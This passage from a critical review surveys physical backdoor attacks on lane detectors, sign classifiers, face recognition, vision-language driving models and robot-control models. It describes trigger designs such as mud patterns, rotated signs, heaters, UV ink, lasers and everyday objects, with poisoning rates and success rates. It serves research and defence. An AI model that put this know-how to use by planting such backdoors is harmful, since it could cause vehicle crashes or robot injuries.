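These angles are hard to convert into changes in steering. If Han and colleagues measured them in the picture, as their illustration of the formula suggests, a 23° error moves a destination 300 pixels further up the image sideways by about 127 pixels. The equivalent distance in metres depends on the camera. The average could also reflect errors of about 20° in every image, or much larger errors in some images and none in others. Han and colleagues claim a success rate of about 96%, but they don't make clear what it counts, and they argue elsewhere that success rates are unsuitable for lane detection.

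They also made a version whose labels look correct, using the resizing trick that *TransCAB* later adopted. Someone checking the image sees a right-hand bend with correct lane boundaries. Once the training software shrinks the image, it shows a left-hand bend with the cones, but the labels still describe the right-hand bend. With this version, the average angle ranged from 21° to 35° across the four detectors.

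### Driving with a backdoored lane detector

For the vehicle trials, Han and colleagues used a Baidu Apollo development car and a smaller unmanned ground vehicle, and placed real cones in a car park and on an ordinary road. Their pictures show all four detectors drawing the wrong lanes on a real road, and the version of the attack with correct-looking labels working at several distances. In one trial, the ground vehicle misidentified a right-hand bend as a left-hand one, turned left and hit roadside trees.

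This is stronger evidence of danger than a wrong label on a video frame, because the vehicle acted on the detector's output. But Han and colleagues report the trials through pictures and videos and don't give a success rate, so the attack may have worked on every attempt or on one in ten. The angles from the digital tests can't supply that rate, because the researchers pasted the cones into those test images at a size and position they chose.

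### Mud on the road or the lens

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Robust Physical-world Backdoor Attacks on Lane Detection*, argue that the cones work only in a narrow range of conditions. Their own attack, BadLANE, uses mud as the trigger. They took shades of brown from pictures of mud and scattered 900 pixels in those shades within a randomly placed 100-pixel-wide square in each poisoned image. The detector learns to respond to enough brown pixels in one area, whatever their shape. Mud on the road or the camera lens should therefore trigger the backdoor from almost any angle.

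To make the trigger work in different weather, the attack uses an image generator trained on mud with simulated sunlight, shadow, rain and snow. For each road image, the generator produces a pattern that affects a lane detector's internal features in much the same way as mud in those conditions. Most of the poisoned images contain these patterns, and a small share contain simulated mud.

The attack can make lanes disappear, straighten them, rotate them or shift them sideways. In the main test, Zhang and colleagues shifted every lane by 60 pixels and poisoned 10% of the TuSimple training images. They counted the share of lane points that the detector placed within 20 pixels of the attacker's position. The table shows this score for LaneATT under simulated changes:

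| Condition | Cones | Mud |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 94% | 94% |
| Trigger moved | 55% | 87% |
| Different shape | 85% | 94% |
| Different viewpoint | 64% | 94% |
| Different size | 93% | 93% |
| Sunlight | 51% | 92% |
| Shadow | 52% | 94% |
| Rain | 79% | 94% |
| Snow | 60% | 92% |

A score of 51% probably means that the attack failed completely, not that it worked half the time. When Zhang and colleagues used the *BadNets* method on PolyLaneNet, the score was about 53% in every condition, including the unchanged one. A detector that ignores the trigger probably gets about the same score. If so, cones in sunlight or shadow had no effect on LaneATT, and the advantage of mud is larger than the raw percentages suggest.

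The comparison is less fair when the trigger moves. Han and colleagues wanted the cones to work only in a particular place, so that ordinary roadworks wouldn't activate the backdoor by accident. The score of 55% after moving them shows that the design works as intended. But the sunlight and shadow results are a weakness, because an attacker can't choose the weather for every passing car.

The scores for other effects are also hard to interpret without a baseline. Every method scored between 86% and 95% when the goal was to straighten the lanes, presumably because most lanes in the test were already nearly straight. The clearest test is lane removal, where a detector that ignores the trigger should score close to zero. In that test, mud scored 91 to 97% on the four detectors, and cones scored 34 to 47%.

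Zhang and colleagues also tested the method with parts removed. Without the generated weather patterns, the average score under changes in weather and light fell by 5 to 10 points, depending on the detector. When they also replaced the shapeless pattern with a fixed brown square, scores under changes of viewpoint and position fell sharply, for example from 92% to 71% on LaneATT. The shapeless pattern seems to provide most of the tolerance to these changes, and it is much simpler to make than the generator.

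Mud is common enough to trigger the backdoor by accident. A car with this backdoor might drift out of its lane on a muddy road near a farm, and the manufacturer would soon receive many complaints. The attack therefore suits someone who wants to cause crashes at random better than someone who wants to choose when and where they happen. A useful further test would show the detector soil, wet leaves and brown lorries and measure how often it fails without an attacker.

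### A small robot in a sandbox

Zhang and colleagues also tested the backdoor on a Jetbot, a small robot car, in an indoor model of a road. It drove along a straight section at 1 km/h, using the backdoored LaneATT and a simple control program that kept it between the lines. An attack succeeded if the robot left its lane. There were 20 runs in each condition:

| Camera and light | Clean road and lens | Mud stickers on the road | Dirty lens |
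|---|---|---|---|
| Level camera, normal indoor light | 5% | 95% | 85% |
| Camera tilted down 30°, normal indoor light | 5% | 90% | 85% |
| Level camera, bright light | 10% | 90% | 75% |

Unlike Han and colleagues' trials, these include success rates and a comparison without the trigger. The robot sometimes left its lane even without the trigger, so a single video of it doing so would have been weak evidence that the attack worked.

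Zhang and colleagues used the backdoored detector in all 180 runs, so their results don't show how an untampered one would perform with the same mud on the lens. Dirt over nearly a tenth of the lens might cause errors in any lane detector, and the stickers were the size of an A4 sheet, which is large on a model road. Running a clean LaneATT with the same stickers and the same dirty lens would show how many of the failures came from the backdoor.

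The robot's speed also matters. At 1 km/h it moves 28 cm a second, so the detector processes many frames while the mud is in view, and the robot has time to drift far for the size of its lane. A car at 80 km/h passes a patch of mud in a fraction of a second, and its steering may smooth out the brief error. Mud on the lens would be more serious because it stays in view.

### From a wrong detection to a wrong manoeuvre

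A recorded drive has an important advantage over the staged videos of people in T-shirts because the camera approaches the trigger at a realistic speed. The recording shows the whole approach, as the sign grows larger, the note becomes visible and the car passes. Researchers can replay it through any detector, as Dunnett and colleagues did two years after Doan and colleagues filmed it. Newer attacks, such as the mug trigger of Liu and colleagues, aren't always tested this way.

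When a detector makes mistakes during the car's approach may matter more than how many it makes. A stop sign 75 cm wide spans about 34 pixels at 60 m in the full-resolution footage, ten times the width of the note on it. A detector that processes the full image might therefore label the sign correctly at first and switch to the wrong label only when the note becomes clear. If the car's software acts on the earlier label, the car should already be braking by then, as it should when the detector loses a pedestrian only at close range.

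*BadDet+* achieved a 62% success rate for cloaking on Faster R-CNN. At that rate, the model would still detect the sign in about 26 of the 68 frames in the approach at 80 km/h, which may be enough for tracking software. A car may also have a map of speed limits, which would conflict with a sudden "110 km/h" at a junction in a town.

A recording can't show how a car would respond to a wrong detection, because the detector doesn't control the car. If the car braked or turned, its camera would record a different scene from then on, and the mistake might correct itself or get worse. The tests with the Jetbot and the ground vehicle that hit the trees included this feedback, but neither shows what a full-size car with tracking, maps and other sensors would do at normal speed.

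*FIGhost* (2025), which uses fluorescent ink on traffic signs instead of stickers, points out that an ordinary physical trigger affects every target that encounters it and that someone has to go back to remove it. A sticker on a stop sign, for example, would affect every passing car with the same backdoor until the attacker returned to take it down.

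## Triggers made of light, heat, ink or rotation

Stickers can be awkward to put on road signs and to remove. Xu, Chen and colleagues (2024) point out in *LaserGuider* that many signs are too high to reach and that someone may see the attacker on each visit. An employee who wears sunglasses as a trigger to pass as a colleague at the office door doesn't have this problem, because he can take them off afterwards. The difficulty matters more when the attacker can't touch the target, such as a passing car or a colleague he wants to lock out.

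Some researchers have therefore tried triggers that an attacker can switch off or undo. A laser pointer leaves nothing behind. The attacker has to put ink or heaters in place beforehand, but can choose when to activate them. A rotated sign gives the least control, since it affects every car with the backdoor until somebody turns it back.

### A stop sign turned on its post

*Just Rotate it* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2022) uses the angle of an object as the trigger. Nearly all stop signs in training pictures are upright, so a tilted one is unusual enough for a classifier to learn as a special case. The attacker rotates a few training pictures, gives them the wrong label and supplies them to whoever trains the model, but does not control the training.

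The tests used GTSRB, a collection of German traffic signs in 43 classes, and the attacker's target label was a 20 km/h speed limit. Rotating a picture normally leaves black triangles in its corners, which could themselves become the trigger, so Wu and colleagues rotated a larger picture and then cropped it. Four stop signs rotated by 45° (0.01% of the training set) made the classifier label 69% of digitally rotated stop signs as the speed limit.

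For the physical test, they taped a phone with a level-measuring app to a real stop sign, turned the sign to each angle and took 30 photographs. These are the attack success rates at the highest poisoning rates they tried:

| Poisoned classes | Poisoning rate | Test images | 15° | 30° | 45° | 90° |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop signs only | 0.05% | Digital | 66% | 87% | 90% | 92% |
| Stop signs only | 0.05% | Real sign | 52% | 88% | 94% | 88% |
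| All classes | 3% | Digital | 72% | 88% | 89% | 88% |
| All classes | 3% | Real sign | 49% | 89% | 97% | 98% |

At 30° and above, the real sign worked about as well as the digital ones. This suggests the classifier had learned the angle of the sign itself, because the training pictures had tilted backgrounds and the photographs didn't. At 15°, the real sign did worse at every poisoning rate, by 14 to 43 percentage points. Real signs and cameras often lean a little, so 15° is probably too close to normal.

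The sample is small. All the photographs show one sign against the same background, and the published percentages are multiples of one ninetieth, which suggests that three trained classifiers were tested on the same 30 pictures. Wu and colleagues don't give the camera's distance or the light level. Heavy JPEG compression or random noise reduced the attack's success rate on the real sign by at most about 10 points, while blur reduced it by about 30.

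The attacker doesn't have to turn the sign to the exact angle used in training. In digital tests, a backdoor trained at 30° worked more than half the time on signs turned anywhere from 25° to 45°.

Randomly rotating training pictures by up to 45° in either direction protects the victim only partially. On traffic signs, this cut the success of the 15°, 30° and 45° triggers to below 1%, but the 90° trigger still worked 74 to 94% of the time. The 30° backdoor also began responding most to signs turned 65° to 80°. This is probably because a poisoned picture that starts at 30° can end up at 75°, while an upright clean one never goes past 45°, so the steepest angles still indicate the attacker's label. Allowing rotations of any angle removed the backdoor, but it can make a left-turn arrow look like a right-turn one.

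Wu and colleagues also tested an object detector with bottles pasted into pictures. With 1% poisoning, the backdoored detector missed 95% of bottles turned by 90°, but a clean detector missed 80%, so most of these misses were not due to the backdoor. The difference was much larger at 30°, where the backdoored detector missed 92% and the clean one 49%.

When shown a real rotated bottle, one backdoored detector detected a person with over 80% confidence, and another failed to detect the bottle. Each result is a single image, without a success rate. The false detection of a person is more convincing because clean detectors often miss rotated bottles too.

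### A sign with a heater behind it

Thermal cameras record the infrared radiation that objects give off, so they can show cars and people in the dark. Their images have one brightness channel and little fine detail. A colourful sticker is a poor trigger for such a camera because all its parts are at nearly the same temperature.

Yin, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor*, use temperature as the trigger instead. They measured objects in thermal images and fitted this formula for the brightness p of a pixel, on a scale from 0 to 255:

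$$p = 1.4221 \times 10^{-4}\, T^4 - 15.476$$

T is the temperature, apparently in degrees Celsius, since values in kelvin would give impossible brightnesses. The brightness p is about 56 (dark grey) at 26.6 °C and about 245 (nearly white) at 36.8 °C. A change of ten degrees therefore greatly alters the camera's image, though a passer-by sees no difference in the object itself.

Yin and colleagues compared insulating cotton, plastic sheets and electric heaters, and chose a heater because its temperature was easiest to control. They attached it to an ordinary-looking sign and switched it with a remote button. The device cost less than $5. For the digital tests, they drew the trigger as a plain block of the right brightness and scaled it to each car.

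The object-affecting and range-affecting attacks both use only poisoned data. In the object-affecting attack, a trigger on a car makes the detector miss that car or label it "person". In the range-affecting attack, one trigger affects every car within a set radius, which depends on the trigger's temperature. The range-affecting attack is possible because a one-stage detector divides the image into a grid, and the cells around a trigger also help to detect nearby cars.

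At first, triggers outside the chosen temperature range still worked more than half the time. Yin and colleagues made the backdoor depend on temperature by adding training images that showed the trigger at the wrong temperature but had the correct labels. Wenger and colleagues had used the same method when they added images of other bandanas to make their trigger more selective.

The highest digital success rate in the abstract is 98.21%, for making YOLOv5 label cars as people with 20% of the training images poisoned. That test used a dark grey trigger with a pixel value of 64. With a much brighter trigger, at 192, the rate was 98% at 20% poisoning, 93% at 5% and 53% at 1%. The range-affecting attack became easier to notice as its radius grew. With a radius of 300 pixels in images 640 pixels wide, average precision for people without the trigger fell by 32 points.

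For the physical tests of the object-affecting attack, the researchers drove a thermal camera through a car park at an air temperature of 32 °C, with triggers beside randomly chosen cars. For the range-affecting attack, they fixed the camera beside a car park and a traffic intersection at 30 °C. The results were:

| Attack and trigger setting | Car labelled "person" | Car missed | Success outside the setting |
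|---|---|---|---|
| Object-affecting, 26.6 °C or below | 98% | 98% | 6–9% |
| Object-affecting, 36.8 °C or above | 97% | 96% | 7–9% |
| Range-affecting, 26.6 °C, 400 pixels | 94% | 96% | 7% |
| Range-affecting, 36.8 °C, 600 pixels | 97% | 98% | 5–6% |

The last column is the most useful part of this test because it shows that the heater acted as a switch. The physical success rates aren't comparable with the digital ones, although they look as good. The digital tests used a public collection of 13,460 street images, while the physical tests used about 2,500 frames from the researchers' own videos. The detector apparently trained on frames from the same recordings, so its training data may have included almost identical views of the same cars.

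Control over range is also rough. The radius is measured in pixels, so it covers a different area of ground depending on where the trigger is. A circle with a radius of 600 pixels wouldn't fit inside the images, which were 1,080 pixels high.

One setting puts the sign at 26.6 °C in air at 30 or 32 °C, but a heater can't cool a sign below air temperature. The figure may be an apparent temperature, since a shiny surface that reflects the cold sky looks cooler to a thermal camera than it is. Either way, a backdoor that responds to cold signs could go off by accident on any cool night. A hot trigger would be safer for the attacker, though harder to distinguish from a sun-warmed sign on a summer afternoon.

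### Ink that glows under ultraviolet light

The trigger in *FIGhost* is a heart drawn on a traffic sign in transparent ink, which glows red under 365-nanometre ultraviolet light. The researchers chose the shape by scoring real graffiti on six measures, including how easy it is to copy and how much it interferes with reading the sign. A small red heart in the upper half of the sign got the best score.

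The attacker controls the training and publishes the finished model. To prepare for real conditions, the researchers photographed the glowing heart at various distances, lamp strengths and levels of ambient light. They couldn't photograph every combination, so they used video interpolation software to generate the frames between pairs of photographs. They then overlaid a random heart from this collection on the sign in each poisoned image, making it partly transparent and scaling it to fit.

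For a sign whose box has height h and width w, the largest square that the heart may fill has sides of length:

$$s = \frac{hw}{4h + 2w}$$

This keeps the heart on the sign even if the sign is a triangle. On the 60 by 60 cm signs in the tests, the resulting heart is about 10 cm wide, slightly larger than a Post-it note.

The researchers tested two object detectors, YOLOv11 and Faster R-CNN, and two vision-language models, LLaVA-1.5 and MiniGPT-4. They tried to hide signs, make blank signs look like stop signs, and make other signs look like stop signs. On 104 photographs, success rates ranged from 94% to 100% across all models and goals. The camera and a 120-watt lamp were both 5 m from the sign, and the ambient light was 1,000 lux.

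Success fell as the surroundings became brighter:

| Ambient light | Faster R-CNN | LLaVA-1.5 | MiniGPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 300 lux | 100% | 100% | 97% |
| 1,000 lux | 100% | 100% | 96% |
| 2,000 lux | 92% | 95% | 91% |
| 3,000 lux | 88% | 90% | 84% |

These light levels are low for a road in daytime. Direct midday sun gives around 100,000 lux, and an overcast sky can give more than 10,000. The attack therefore looks most practical at dusk, at night under street lamps or in deep shade.

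A separate weather test seems to contradict this, with success rates of 91 to 96% in sunny conditions. Rates in rain and fog were 88 to 93%. Only the weather was supposed to change, but an open road on a sunny day is far brighter than 1,000 lux. The sign may have been in shade, or the sun may have been low.

A weaker lamp also reduced success, to between 84% and 89% at 40 watts for the three models tested. Moving the lamp up to 5 m away made little difference, but the attack may fail when the lamp is beyond 20 m. The attack became much less effective when the camera was more than 20 m from the sign. With the camera from the earlier pixel calculations, a 10 cm heart at 20 m spans about 14 pixels in the full image and only 2 after the detector shrinks the image to 640 pixels wide.

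*FIGhost* argues that the loss at long range doesn't matter, since a car decides what to do only once it is close enough to read the sign. The argument holds for a false stop sign, which could make a car brake suddenly at 15 m, but it is less convincing for hiding a real stop sign, which the car may already have detected from further away.

Nobody sees the ink heart until the lamp comes on, but the ink stays on the sign afterwards, so anyone who suspects an attack could find it with an ultraviolet torch.

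### A laser pointer from 30 metres away

A laser spot requires no preparation of the sign. Xu and colleagues tested red, green and blue laser pointers on traffic signs in Chinese streets. One person aimed the pointer from more than 30 m away while another photographed the sign with a phone from 5 to 30 m away. The team collected 676 photographs with a laser spot and cropped each one around the sign.

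The attacker only supplies training data. Xu and colleagues drew coloured spots on 806 of 16,130 sign pictures (5%) and relabelled them "stop and yield". The first version of the attack worked on less than 40% of the real photographs. They then adjusted the drawn spots' position, size and transparency, and whether the centre was brighter. The final success rates were 90.5% for red, 93.2% for green and 95.3% for blue. A clean classifier never gave the attacker's label, so glare alone can't explain the results.

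The attack would probably succeed less often in a new location. For each adjustment, the researchers trained a classifier, tested it on the laser photographs and kept the setting that worked best, then reported the success rate on the same photographs. When they used the chosen settings to poison other kinds of model, the rates ranged from 71% to 99.5%, again on the same photographs.

Part of the improvement is probably real, however. Position had the most influence, and spots in random places worked better than spots in the centre. On GoogLeNet, one of the other models, this change alone raised the red laser's success rate from 41% to 82%. An attacker could choose random positions without any test photographs, since other triggers also became more reliable when their position varied in training.

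Drawn spots worked better than real ones for training. When Xu and colleagues replaced 10 to 50 of the drawn spots with photographs of real ones, the attack succeeded less often. They suggest that drawing makes it easier to cover a wide range of appearances. By contrast, Doan and colleagues found that pasted triggers fail on detectors. But Xu and colleagues had an easier task, because the sign filled most of each cropped picture and the best drawn spots were a third to a half as wide as the sign.

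The backdoor depended on the colour of the spots. A classifier trained on red spots responded to green ones only 5% of the time, and one trained on green spots responded to red ones 2% of the time. Random coloured glare should therefore rarely trigger the backdoor.

Xu and colleagues describe lasers as resistant to bright light, rain and fog, but they give no light measurements or separate results for these conditions. They note that strong daylight makes a spot look more transparent. Spots that were too dim or too bright were a common cause of failure. Some overexposed blue spots looked like an arrow, so the classifier predicted a different sign.

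Aiming would be harder in a real attack than in the photographs. At 30 m, a hand movement of a tenth of a degree shifts the spot by about 5 cm, and the attacker has to keep the spot on the sign while the car approaches. *FIGhost* also objects that people can see a laser and trace it to the attacker.

### A lamp that puts stripes on a face

Many phone cameras have a rolling shutter, which records an image one line at a time. If a lamp flickers during the recording, some lines are bright and others dark. For example, if the camera reads 100,000 lines a second and the lamp flickers 1,000 times a second, each flicker covers 100 lines, about 50 bright followed by 50 dark. People in the room see steady light because the flicker is too fast for them to notice.

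In *Light Can Hack Your Face! Black-box Backdoor Attack on Face Recognition Systems*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2020) use LED lamps in several colours, flickering slightly out of step, to put coloured stripes across a face. They search for an effective pattern by repeatedly changing the lamp settings and checking the recogniser's output, so they don't need to know how the model works.

The attacker installs the lamps where the victim will register with a face-recognition system, so the victim's picture is stored with stripes and the correct name. Later, the attacker stands under a similar lamp, and the system may match his striped face to the victim's. This is a clean-label backdoor if the system retrains on new faces. If the system only stores an embedding of the picture, the attack doesn't affect training and so isn't strictly a backdoor, although Li and colleagues use the term for both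 cases.

The success rate within three attempts was up to 88% in simulation but only up to 40% with real lamps and two phones, a Samsung and a Huawei. If each attempt had the same independent chance of success, 40% would mean about 16% per attempt. That could still be enough against a phone that allows several tries.

According to Xu and colleagues, the lamp has to be very close to both the face and the camera. Other light in the room should also weaken the stripes, because it brightens the dark lines as well as the light ones. A camera that records all its lines at once would show no stripes, and an exposure lasting many flickers would average out most of the striping.

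### Reflections in glass and laser pulses

Reflections are common in photographs taken through a window. Liu, Ma and colleagues (2020), in *Reflection Backdoor*, use them as a clean-label trigger and calculate the poisoned image as:

$$x_{\text{poisoned}} = x + x_R * k$$

Here x is the original picture, $x_R$ is a picture of the reflected scene, and * applies the filter k to $x_R$. One version of k only makes the reflection fainter. Another blurs it, as happens when the camera focuses on the objects behind the glass. A third produces two shifted copies, as thick glass does by reflecting light from both its front and back surfaces.

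Liu and colleagues report success rates of at least 75% with less than 3.3% of the training images poisoned. They also used the formula to add reflections to the test images, so these triggers are digital but based on a physical model. *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving* (2025) uses a similar formula on pictures from a car's front camera.

A camera test would need a real pane of glass and a way to control what it reflects. It should also include ordinary reflections, since a backdoor that responded to any reflection would often activate by accident, for example near shop windows. The formula only adds the reflection to the scene, but a camera's automatic exposure may also darken the whole picture when the glass is bright.

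Triggers can also behave differently in simulation than in reality for LiDAR sensors, which many self-driving cars use alongside cameras. These sensors send out laser pulses and calculate distance from the time each pulse takes to return. A trigger's shape affects where the pulses land, and its material affects how much light comes back. A black cloth and a white board of the same size can look alike in a simulation that includes only shape, but the real sensor may receive far fewer returns from the cloth. *MOBA*, a 2026 attack on LiDAR detectors, therefore models how materials reflect light.

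## Trials on robots and on driving models that also use language

A detector's wrong label causes harm only if something acts on it, and newer systems have fewer steps between the camera and the action. Some experimental cars send camera images and a written question to a vision-language model, which outputs advice such as "slow down". Ordinary planning software then turns that advice into steering and braking. A robot's vision-language-action model takes camera images and an instruction such as "put the bowl on the plate", and outputs the movement directly.

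The attacker trains the model to give bad advice or make a wrong movement instead of outputting a wrong label. Researchers usually measure success per task, so the baseline is how often the robot fails without a trigger.

### A red balloon in front of a car

Early driving systems that used language models gave the model a written description of a simplified simulated scene, according to *Natural Reflection Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Model for Autonomous Driving*. Newer ones take the camera image directly, so an object in the street can act as a trigger.

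Ni, Ye and colleagues (2024), in *Physical Backdoor Attack can Jeopardize Driving with Vision-Large-Language Models*, used everyday objects as triggers. Their attack, BadVLMDriver, makes the driving model recommend sudden braking or acceleration when it receives a picture of, for example, a pedestrian with a red balloon. The attacker fine-tunes the model and supplies it to a car maker.

They used an image editor to add the trigger to 3,000 front-camera pictures from nuScenes, a public driving dataset. The untampered model then described the safe action for each edited picture, and another language model rewrote its answer, for example by changing "slow down" to "brake suddenly" but keeping the reason. Training used each edited picture with its rewritten answer, alongside the original picture with an ordinary answer.

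Both the rewriting and the pairing helped keep the model from giving the dangerous advice on pictures without the trigger. When all the poisoned pictures had the same stock answer, the model gave that advice on 35 to 83% of trigger-free pictures. When it was trained without the original pictures, it gave the advice on nearly all trigger-free pictures.

On edited test pictures, the attack worked 58 to 90% of the time with LLaVA-1.5 and 57 to 79% with MiniGPT-4, the two models that *FIGhost* also attacked with glowing ink. Ni and colleagues then tested LLaVA-1.5 on 25 real photographs of traffic cones, 25 of footballs and 100 of people holding balloons. They found some of these photographs online. The attack worked 65 to 92% of the time, and the balloon made the model advise accelerating 92% of the time. Rates of 65% and 70% aren't possible with exactly 25 photographs, so the counts may be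 approximate.

The 92% is a rate of bad advice. Ni and colleagues didn't drive a car with the model, so they didn't measure collisions, and planning software or an emergency brake might override the advice.

False alarms could also expose the backdoor. With the balloon trigger, the model recommended sudden acceleration on 1.1% of the unedited nuScenes test pictures. If a car queried the model once a second and the errors were independent, there would be a false alarm about every minute and a half.

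### Building an error into a robot's movement

*FlowHijack* (An, Luo and colleagues, 2026) uses ordinary states of a room as triggers, such as an upside-down cup or an open drawer. The attacker fine-tunes π0, an openly available robot model, and publishes the result as an improved version.

π0 produces movements by flow matching. Training mixes a demonstrated movement A with random noise ε:

$$A^{\tau} = \tau A + (1-\tau)\,\varepsilon$$

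The network learns to predict the direction from the noise to the movement, A − ε. When the robot runs, the network starts from pure noise at τ = 0 and changes it in small steps along the predicted direction. By τ = 1, the noise has become a short sequence of arm movements.

For images with the trigger, An and colleagues replace A with a harmful movement, but only while τ is between 0 and 0.4. The early steps set the course that later steps refine, so an early error carries through to the end. With a cut-off of 0.1, the attack worked only 24% of the time.

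One harmful movement locks the arm in a fixed pose. The other adds a small constant offset to the correct movement, so the gripper heads for the right object but misses it. An extra loss term keeps the predicted steps about as large as normal ones, to avoid jerky motion that a speed monitor would detect. Adding this term requires control of fine-tuning, so the attacker can't rely on a few bad demonstrations alone.

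An and colleagues tested this on LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks for a robot arm, with 5 of the 50 demonstrations for each task poisoned. The results for the offset movement were:

| LIBERO task group | Clean model, tasks completed | Backdoored model, tasks completed without trigger | Attack success, object-state trigger | Attack success, background trigger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIBERO-10 | 85% | 83% | 64% | 89% |
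| Goal | 96% | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Object | 99% | 99% | 73% | 67% |
| Spatial | 97% | 96% | 91% | 100% |

The third column is for the model with the object-state trigger. A separate table in *FlowHijack* gives 100% instead of 91% for that trigger in the Spatial group.

An and colleagues adapted an earlier attack, BadVLA, to π0. It worked at least 95% of the time with a white square pasted into the image, but with the object-state trigger it worked only 11% of the time in the Goal group and 13% in the Spatial group. Robot models normally learn to ignore whether a cup is upside down, which may explain why that trigger is harder to teach.

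An and colleagues define attack success as the share of tasks that fail with the trigger present. They reported an attack success rate of 0% in every group for a model trained without the attack term, although that model failed about 16% of the LIBERO-10 tasks without any trigger. They may have counted only tasks that the robot otherwise completes. If so, the 0% is a useful control showing that the trigger alone doesn't cause failures.

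The backdoor depended on the cup's orientation. In the Goal group, the robot failed about 10% of the time when the cup was upright or on its side. Changing the cup's size by a factor of two or moving it made little difference.

### The same attack on a Franka arm

An and colleagues also used a real Franka arm with two cameras. They recorded ten demonstrations for each of ten tasks, half at a desk and half in a kitchen setting. The triggers included an open drawer, a covered cup, a white bag in the background and a bystander in a plaid shirt.

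In one example, the arm normally picked up an ink bottle, but when the white bag was in view, it hovered away from the bottle and its gripper closed on nothing. In another, covering a cup made the gripper stop short of the bowl it was supposed to lift.

They report that the backdoored robot "consistently" failed with the trigger but give no success rate, number of runs, or results for a clean model with the bag in view. The clean-model comparison matters more here than in simulation, because a policy fine-tuned on ten demonstrations of a task might fail after any change in the background. The high rates in the table therefore apply only to simulated arms.

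### Swapping the objects in an instruction

*Robot Collapse* (Wang, Pan and colleagues, 2024) gives more detailed results from a real robot arm. Its attack, TrojanRobot, targets robots built from separate parts: a language model that splits the instruction into steps, a vision model that finds the objects, and a program that moves the arm. The attacker is an untrusted contractor who assembles the system and inserts an extra module between the language model and the vision model.

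The module receives the camera image and the list of objects in the instruction. Normally it returns the list unchanged. When the trigger is in view, it reorders the list, so the robot may pick up the object that should have stayed in place.

Wang and colleagues first fine-tuned a small vision-language model to serve as the module, using 270 phone photographs, half of which showed the trigger, a yellow CD. They then tried a larger model, giving it a hidden written prompt instead of training it. The prompt could make the robot swap objects, leave everything in place or handle an object of the attacker's choice.

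They ran 18 everyday tasks three times on a UR3e arm with each of four vision models. The average success rates were:

| Attack | Simulated robots | Real arm |
|---|---|---|
| Swap objects, trained module | 58% | 17% |
| Swap objects, hidden prompt | 86% | 35% |
| Leave objects in place, hidden prompt | 86% | 56% |
| Handle the attacker's object, hidden prompt | 90% | 44% |

Only the first row shows a backdoor learned in training. The other rows show a malicious program that uses a physical trigger. Such a program is still dangerous but requires different checks.

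The real arm completed only 59% of its tasks even without the extra module, so the attacks that require a specific movement may have failed partly because the robot was unreliable. Ordinary failures could make the attack that leaves objects in place seem more successful, because a robot that fails to pick anything up also leaves everything where it was.

The trained module often failed to recognise the CD. On separate test images containing the trigger, it responded correctly to 42% when the camera was within 15° of its reference angle, but to none at 60 to 75°. It also did worse on pictures from the robot's own camera than on phone pictures like those used in training. The robot's camera was mounted on its arm, so its view of the trigger could change as the arm moved.

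GoBA, a 2025 attack by Zhou and colleagues, also uses physical objects as triggers but trains the robot to pursue a goal the attacker chooses. *When Backdoors Can Be Switched Off* (Syeda and Elmahallawy, 2026) classes GoBA as an attack that doesn't need access to the model's internals. GoBA is therefore more relevant than *FlowHijack* to a company that buys demonstrations but does its own fine-tuning.

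### Triggers from a robot's feet and joints

A physical trigger can also reach a robot through sensors other than its cameras. In *STEPTRIGGER*, Zhang, Obidov and Yang (2026) used a patch of small stones as the trigger. When a four-legged robot walks over the stones, sensors in its feet record an unusual pattern of pressure, and the backdoored planner then sends the robot towards a blue cylinder that stands in for a person.

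Pressure also jumps when the robot starts walking, brushes a wall or hits something. Zhang and colleagues therefore paired 1,311 of these false alarms with harmless targets in the data, and only 124 examples from the stone patch with the attack target. In a test of 240 planner outputs, the attack activated in 61 of 80 cases with the patch, 6 of 80 false alarms and 1 of 80 ordinary cases.

These experiments ran in Gazebo, a robot simulator, and the main test scored the planner's answers one at a time. Zhang and colleagues leave trials on a real robot to future work. They describe the test cases as held out, but training used all 124 patch examples in their data set, so it isn't clear where the 80 in the test came from. The planner also receives a map, so it might have learned where the patch was instead of how it felt. Moving the stones would test this.

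Syeda and Elmahallawy made a backdoor depend on several conditions at once. In one version, it needs an altered reading of the robot arm's starting position, a faint checkerboard over the camera image and the word "disrupt" added to the instruction. The word "restore" switches it off even when the altered reading and the checkerboard remain.

The test used 100 frames from each of two sets of recorded robot data. With all three conditions present, the predicted first movement matched the attacker's in 71% of frames from one set and 63% from the other. With "restore", it never matched. A version without the trigger words was less selective. On one data set, the full trigger worked 43% of the time and an incomplete one 46%.

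The researchers applied both sensor triggers digitally, changing the joint readings regardless of the arm's real position and adding the checkerboard to the image files. They filmed a real DOFBOT arm drifting away from its target and recovering, but they had scripted those movements, and no backdoored model controlled the arm. The trigger words also limit the attack, because someone who can edit a robot's instructions could ask for something harmful directly.

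### Painting over the trigger

Li, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *When Attention Betrays*, tested a defence called Bera on real robots. A vision-language-action model divides each image into patches and turns each patch into a list of numbers, called a visual token. Li and colleagues found that a backdoored model's early layers process a triggered image almost normally, but its later layers give far more weight to the patches that contain the trigger.

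Bera uses recordings of successful, trigger-free tasks to learn what normal tokens look like. It marks a token b as suspicious if:

$$(b-\mu)^{\top}\,\Sigma^{-1}\,(b-\mu) > c$$

Here μ is the average normal token, Σ describes how normal tokens vary, and c is a cut-off. A token must also have unusually high weight in the later layers. Bera then blanks out the matching patches, fills them in from their surroundings with an image-reconstruction network, and gives the repaired picture to the robot model. The robot model needs no retraining, but its operator must have access to its internal tokens.

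For the main test, Li and colleagues trained two robot models with 30% of the demonstrations poisoned. The trigger was a checkerboard that filled 10% of the camera's view, and the attacker's movements included hitting a teddy bear or the table. They ran 30 trials per task, with these attack success rates:

| Task | OpenVLA, no defence | OpenVLA, Bera | DexGraspVLA, no defence | DexGraspVLA, Bera |
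|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasp a drinks can | 97% | 7% | 97% | 3% |
| Lift a cube | 93% | 3% | 90% | 10% |
| Pull out a tissue | 93% | 3% | 93% | 13% |
| Shake hands | 90% | 7% | 93% | 7% |

The results without a defense are better evidence that the attack works on hardware than the Franka examples are, because they come from a known number of trials and the robot made a movement it was unlikely to make by accident. However, the trigger was large and close to the camera.

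Bera lowered success on clean tasks by at most one trial in 30. With DeDe, an earlier defence that blanks out random parts of the image, attacks still succeeded 20 to 63% of the time. But one successful attack in only 30 trials is consistent with a true attack success rate as high as about 17%.

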